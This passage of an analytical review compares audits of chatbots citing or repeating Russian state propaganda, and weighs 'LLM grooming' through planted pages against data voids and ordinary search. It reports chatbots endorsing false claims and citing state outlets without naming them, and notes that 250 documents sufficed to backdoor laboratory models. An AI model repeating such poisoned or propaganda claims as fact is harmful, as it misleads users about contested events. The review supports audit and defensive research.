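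NewsGuard also didn't test similar false claims that the network had never published. Chatbots may accept leading questions about any obscure falsehood at a similar rate. Since the network copies its stories from elsewhere, a chatbot could also have picked up a claim from the original source.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates. In April 2025 they gave four chatbots 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, three about widely debunked claims, and five that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They entered each prompt into each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), only four of which used them to support a false claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports",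 which could still lend it credibility.

Their results also show that citing the network and repeating a falsehood are separate problems. Copilot produced almost all the Pravda links, while Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 14 of the 21 false answers. Gemini may have retrieved the material without citing it, or it may just have agreed with the question. It was also the least consistent chatbot, with answers to the same prompt differing on the false claim 17% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the others.

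### Sanctioned sources and obscure claims

Later audits covered more than the Pravda network. In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) counted how often four chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state. The study used 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. About 18% of answers cited such a source. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. Only two links led to the Pravda network. The study didn't count how many answers were false.

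*GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, examined a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded it, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles and collected 3,000 answers from five models in English, French and German.

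Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. One OpenAI model cited the foundation as evidence that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian warehouses. OpenAI replied that it had retired this model, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what the public saw.

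In *AI Manipulation*, Miller and colleagues (2026) also argue that the foundation configured its website for machines. They report that 98% of the pages they audited had a setting that lets AI crawlers extract unlimited text. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, replies that a standard WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically. The post also reports finding the setting on the Euronews article that launched the study, and the article's code does contain it. The setting is therefore very weak evidence that a site is targeting AI.

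The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rates. It deliberately focused on data voids, subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream news hardly covered. In 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim 70% of the time and Mistral Large 71%.

Answers counted as repeating a claim even if they attributed it to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers in which it repeated one, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. The same model's answers could also vary widely between attempts. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from an unqualified yes to finding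 no evidence that Russia had.

### Why the rates differ

The headline rates count different things, and other counts from the same answers can be much higher or lower.

| Audit | What the headline rate counts | Headline rate | Another count from the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeated a false claim, with or without a caveat | 33.6% | Linked to a false Pravda article: 12% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported a false claim | 5% | Cited a Pravda site: 8% |
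| Maristany de las Casas | Cited a source tied to the Russian state | 18% | The same, for neutral questions only: 11% |
| Miller and colleagues | Endorsed claims or treated them as legitimate | 16.6% | Including answers that didn't mention the sanctions: 47.5% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Repeated a contested or false claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% | Presented the claim as true: 20% and 34% |

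Suppose that 100 answers include five that endorse a false claim, 25 that repeat it with a warning and ten that mention it only to debunk it, and that all 40 cite a propaganda site. An auditor could correctly report 5%, 30% or 40%, depending on whether the audit counts endorsements, all repetitions of the claim or citations of the site. Reporting 5% would be too reassuring if many readers ignored the warnings, while reporting 40% would treat debunking as a failure.

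The choice of questions matters at least as much. If a question is about an obscure event that only pro-Kremlin sites describe, a chatbot has little else to retrieve. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but few people ask them. The Global Disinformation Index's 70% is based on a selected set of difficult questions, so we can't use it as the rate for questions about Russia in general.

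Auditors also disagree about which sources count as propaganda. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from an American think tank, reports that 57% of answers contained "state-aligned propaganda". Its top sources included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda and China Daily. Every prompt asked the chatbot to cite its sources. Counting links can also understate the rate. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources, so researchers had to identify them from the text.

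The number of chatbots that failed at least once is even less informative. NewsGuard found that all ten repeated disinformation, but a chatbot that did so only 5% of the time would have a 90% chance of doing it at least once in 45 independent answers. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) asked five chatbots four questions each and found links to Kremlin-funded or pro-Kremlin sites in answers from four of them. This shows that the problem was easy to find in the Baltic states, but it doesn't give a usable rate.

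### Russian-language answers about elections

Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, ran a far larger audit for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. They collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews, and counted citations of sources that hostile states own or influence. Such sources appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones.

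Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* attributes only 44 of the 4,531 hostile citations (1%) to the Pravda network. The assistants much more often cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik, the online encyclopedia Ruwiki and long-established Russian-language websites. These are mostly open sources of Russian state views that existed well before anyone worried about grooming chatbots.

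The rate also didn't rise as the vote approached, as it probably would have if a large campaign had been adding material to influence the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences came mainly from how the assistants retrieve sources, not from coordinated interference. A steady rate doesn't rule out a campaign that had finished planting its material before the measurements began.

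By contrast, the centre's director, Jānis Sārts, had said in September 2026 that deliberate poisoning was the most likely explanation, according to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на кремлевские источники* (2026), a Latvian news report. A similar test in another country, which the report doesn't name, had not found the same pattern. In the November study's comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources, against at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali. Much of the effect is therefore tied to the Russian language, even when the subject isn't Latvia.

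Chatbots cited hostile sources more often in answers about Latvia than about Sweden, in both English and Russian. In English, the rate was 9.8% for Latvia but no more than 0.6% for Sweden. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the stronger effect in Latvia to its Russian-language media environment, which reflects Russia's long effort to influence Russian speakers abroad.

Product design also makes a large difference. For Russian-language questions about Latvia, the rate was 57.5% for Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI Search. Gemini and AI Overviews are both Google products, but their rates differed almost threefold, so developers can probably reduce these citations by changing how a product selects sources.

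The answers in this study were generally factual, and citing a state outlet does not in itself make an answer false. The clearer problem was that only 42 of the 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media named the outlet in the main text. A reader could easily mistake a Russian government view for that of an independent source, even if each sentence was accurate.

### Grooming, data voids or ordinary search

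Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. If the Pravda network had saturated the material chatbots draw on, they would expect its sites to appear in answers to many kinds of question. But of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from NewsGuard's highly specific prompts, 20 from the researchers' own prompts based on obscure Pravda stories, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

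This is fairly good evidence against saturation, but it doesn't rule out deliberate planting. A propagandist who wants a chatbot to find a page has good reason to choose a subject with no competing pages, as Thomas Germain did with his hot-dog contest. Any newly invented event also begins as a data void, because reputable outlets have nothing to report until somebody debunks it.

The NATO study is also a problem for the data-void account, because a general shortage of information can't explain why hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The rate was 54.3% for questions about history, language and minorities, and 52.9% for questions about party positions.

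A narrower version of the account might still hold. Reliable coverage of Latvian politics may be plentiful in Latvian but scarcer in Russian, so an assistant that searches in Russian for a Russian-speaking user would find more state sources. Researchers could test this by making an assistant search in Latvian and answer in Russian. If hostile citations fell to around 4%, the search language would be the main cause.

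The competing explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where the lean should appear | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming through training | On targeted subjects, even with web search switched off | Training a new model without the planted text |
| Grooming through retrieval | On targeted subjects, with links to planted pages or copies of them | Adding or removing those pages |
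| Data voids | On subjects with little reliable coverage | Publishing reliable coverage |
| Ordinary search in one language | On many subjects, with links to established outlets in that language | Searching in another language or ranking sources differently |

The NATO results are most consistent with ordinary search. Counting Pravda links could miss planted stories that reached the assistants through other sites. For example, Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. But such copies would have to be very common to explain most of the gap between the Russian and Latvian results.

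A user's own wording can also bias a chatbot's answers, even without an attacker. When researchers asked about discrimination against Latvia's Russian speakers, 80% of answers cited at least one hostile-state source, compared with 56.7% when they asked neutrally about minority-language rights. ISD found the same tendency when it compared neutral and malicious questions.

Pages that Sputnik wrote to persuade human readers are propaganda but not manipulated inputs. A chatbot that draws on them can give answers that favour Russia without anyone having attacked it.

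### Retrieval or training

Almost all the direct evidence from these audits concerns retrieval. A link in an answer shows that the chatbot probably fetched the page, but the claim may have come from elsewhere. Retrieval can change an answer within a day, and the effect can end once the search tool stops returning the page. An effect from training would persist without web access, usually until the developer retrained or replaced the model, and would leave no link.

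The flyingpenguin post criticises the Demos test for not distinguishing retrieval from training. The 437 unique links that Miller reports make retrieval the more likely explanation for many of the answers, but switching off web search would have been a better test. Even a false answer without web search would not prove that training was responsible, because the model might accept whatever the question assumes. Researchers could check this by also asking about similar claims they had invented and never published. If a model accepted the invented claims as often as the planted ones, its answers would provide no evidence of poisoned training data.

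None of the audits included this comparison. The Pravda network has published millions of articles, far more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in laboratory models. But getting a model to state a false claim about Ukraine as fact is a different task, because the claim has to outweigh honest coverage of the same subject.

### How many people see such answers

The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. For each country, the calculation is roughly

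population × share using chatbots for news × Ukraine's share of searches × prompts per visit × 18%.

**News visits.** The group multiplied each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, and assumed that each of these users makes one visit a month. This assumption underestimates the total because regular users visit more often, but including young children in the population overestimates it.

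Google Trends scores searches relative to each other, so Ukraine's share of search interest depends on which other subjects the researchers include. In the group's example, one subject scores 50 and another 100, which gives the first a share of 33%. Adding a third subject that also scores 100 would cut the first subject's share to 20%. People may also ask chatbots about different subjects than they search for on Google.

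The average number of prompts per visit comes from a study of chatbot use in general. The group thinks people ask more questions when the subject is news, which is plausible but untested.

The 18% is the rate at which the chatbots ISD tested cited sources tied to the Russian state. Two-thirds of ISD's questions were biased or malicious, and real users probably ask such questions less often. Using the 11% rate for neutral questions lowers the estimate to about 308,000. But the true rate could be higher if most people use ChatGPT, because it cited the most Russian sources and ISD gave its four chatbots equal weight.

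As a rough check, the German figures imply that 4% of Germans, or about 3.3 million people, use chatbots for news and receive around 700,000 answers about Ukraine a month. That is about one answer a month for every five users, which doesn't seem excessive. But some errors raise the total and others lower it, so the group has no good reason to treat it as a conservative minimum.

The total also doesn't estimate grooming, although the group introduces it as a measure of exposure to "groomed outputs". ISD found two Pravda links in 300 answers. If each was in a separate answer, the same calculation gives about 19,000 answers a month with a Pravda link, but two links are far too few for a reliable estimate. None of these figures measures how many people believed a false claim.

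### What would establish the cause

The Global Disinformation Index came closest to testing what a chatbot would have answered without planted pages. It blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 matched pairs of answers, with and without the block. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the block and one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other.

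Claude may have found the same claims on other sites, so a better test would also remove those copies. The sample was too small, since a test with 34 pairs could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points. Reliably detecting a drop from 33% to 23% would take roughly 300 independent answers in each condition. Those answers would have to come from many different questions, because asking one question 300 times mostly measures how Claude answers that question.

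Auditors could use timing to gather more evidence. They could collect new false claims from the sources that the Pravda network usually copies, and question chatbots about them before and after the network republishes some of them. Suppose false answers rose from 4% to 20% for the republished claims and from 5% to 9% for the others. If the two sets of claims were otherwise similar, the network's contribution would be about 12 percentage points. The sets might differ, however, because the network could favour stories that are already spreading.

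Neither test would show why somebody published the pages. Ordinary propaganda can also affect a chatbot, so proving deliberate grooming would require evidence of the publisher's aims, such as internal plans.

Auditors would also need to know what people ask chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies release aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Researchers could then draw test questions from that data and weight the results by how often people ask each kind of question. This would give a much better estimate of how many users receive an altered answer.
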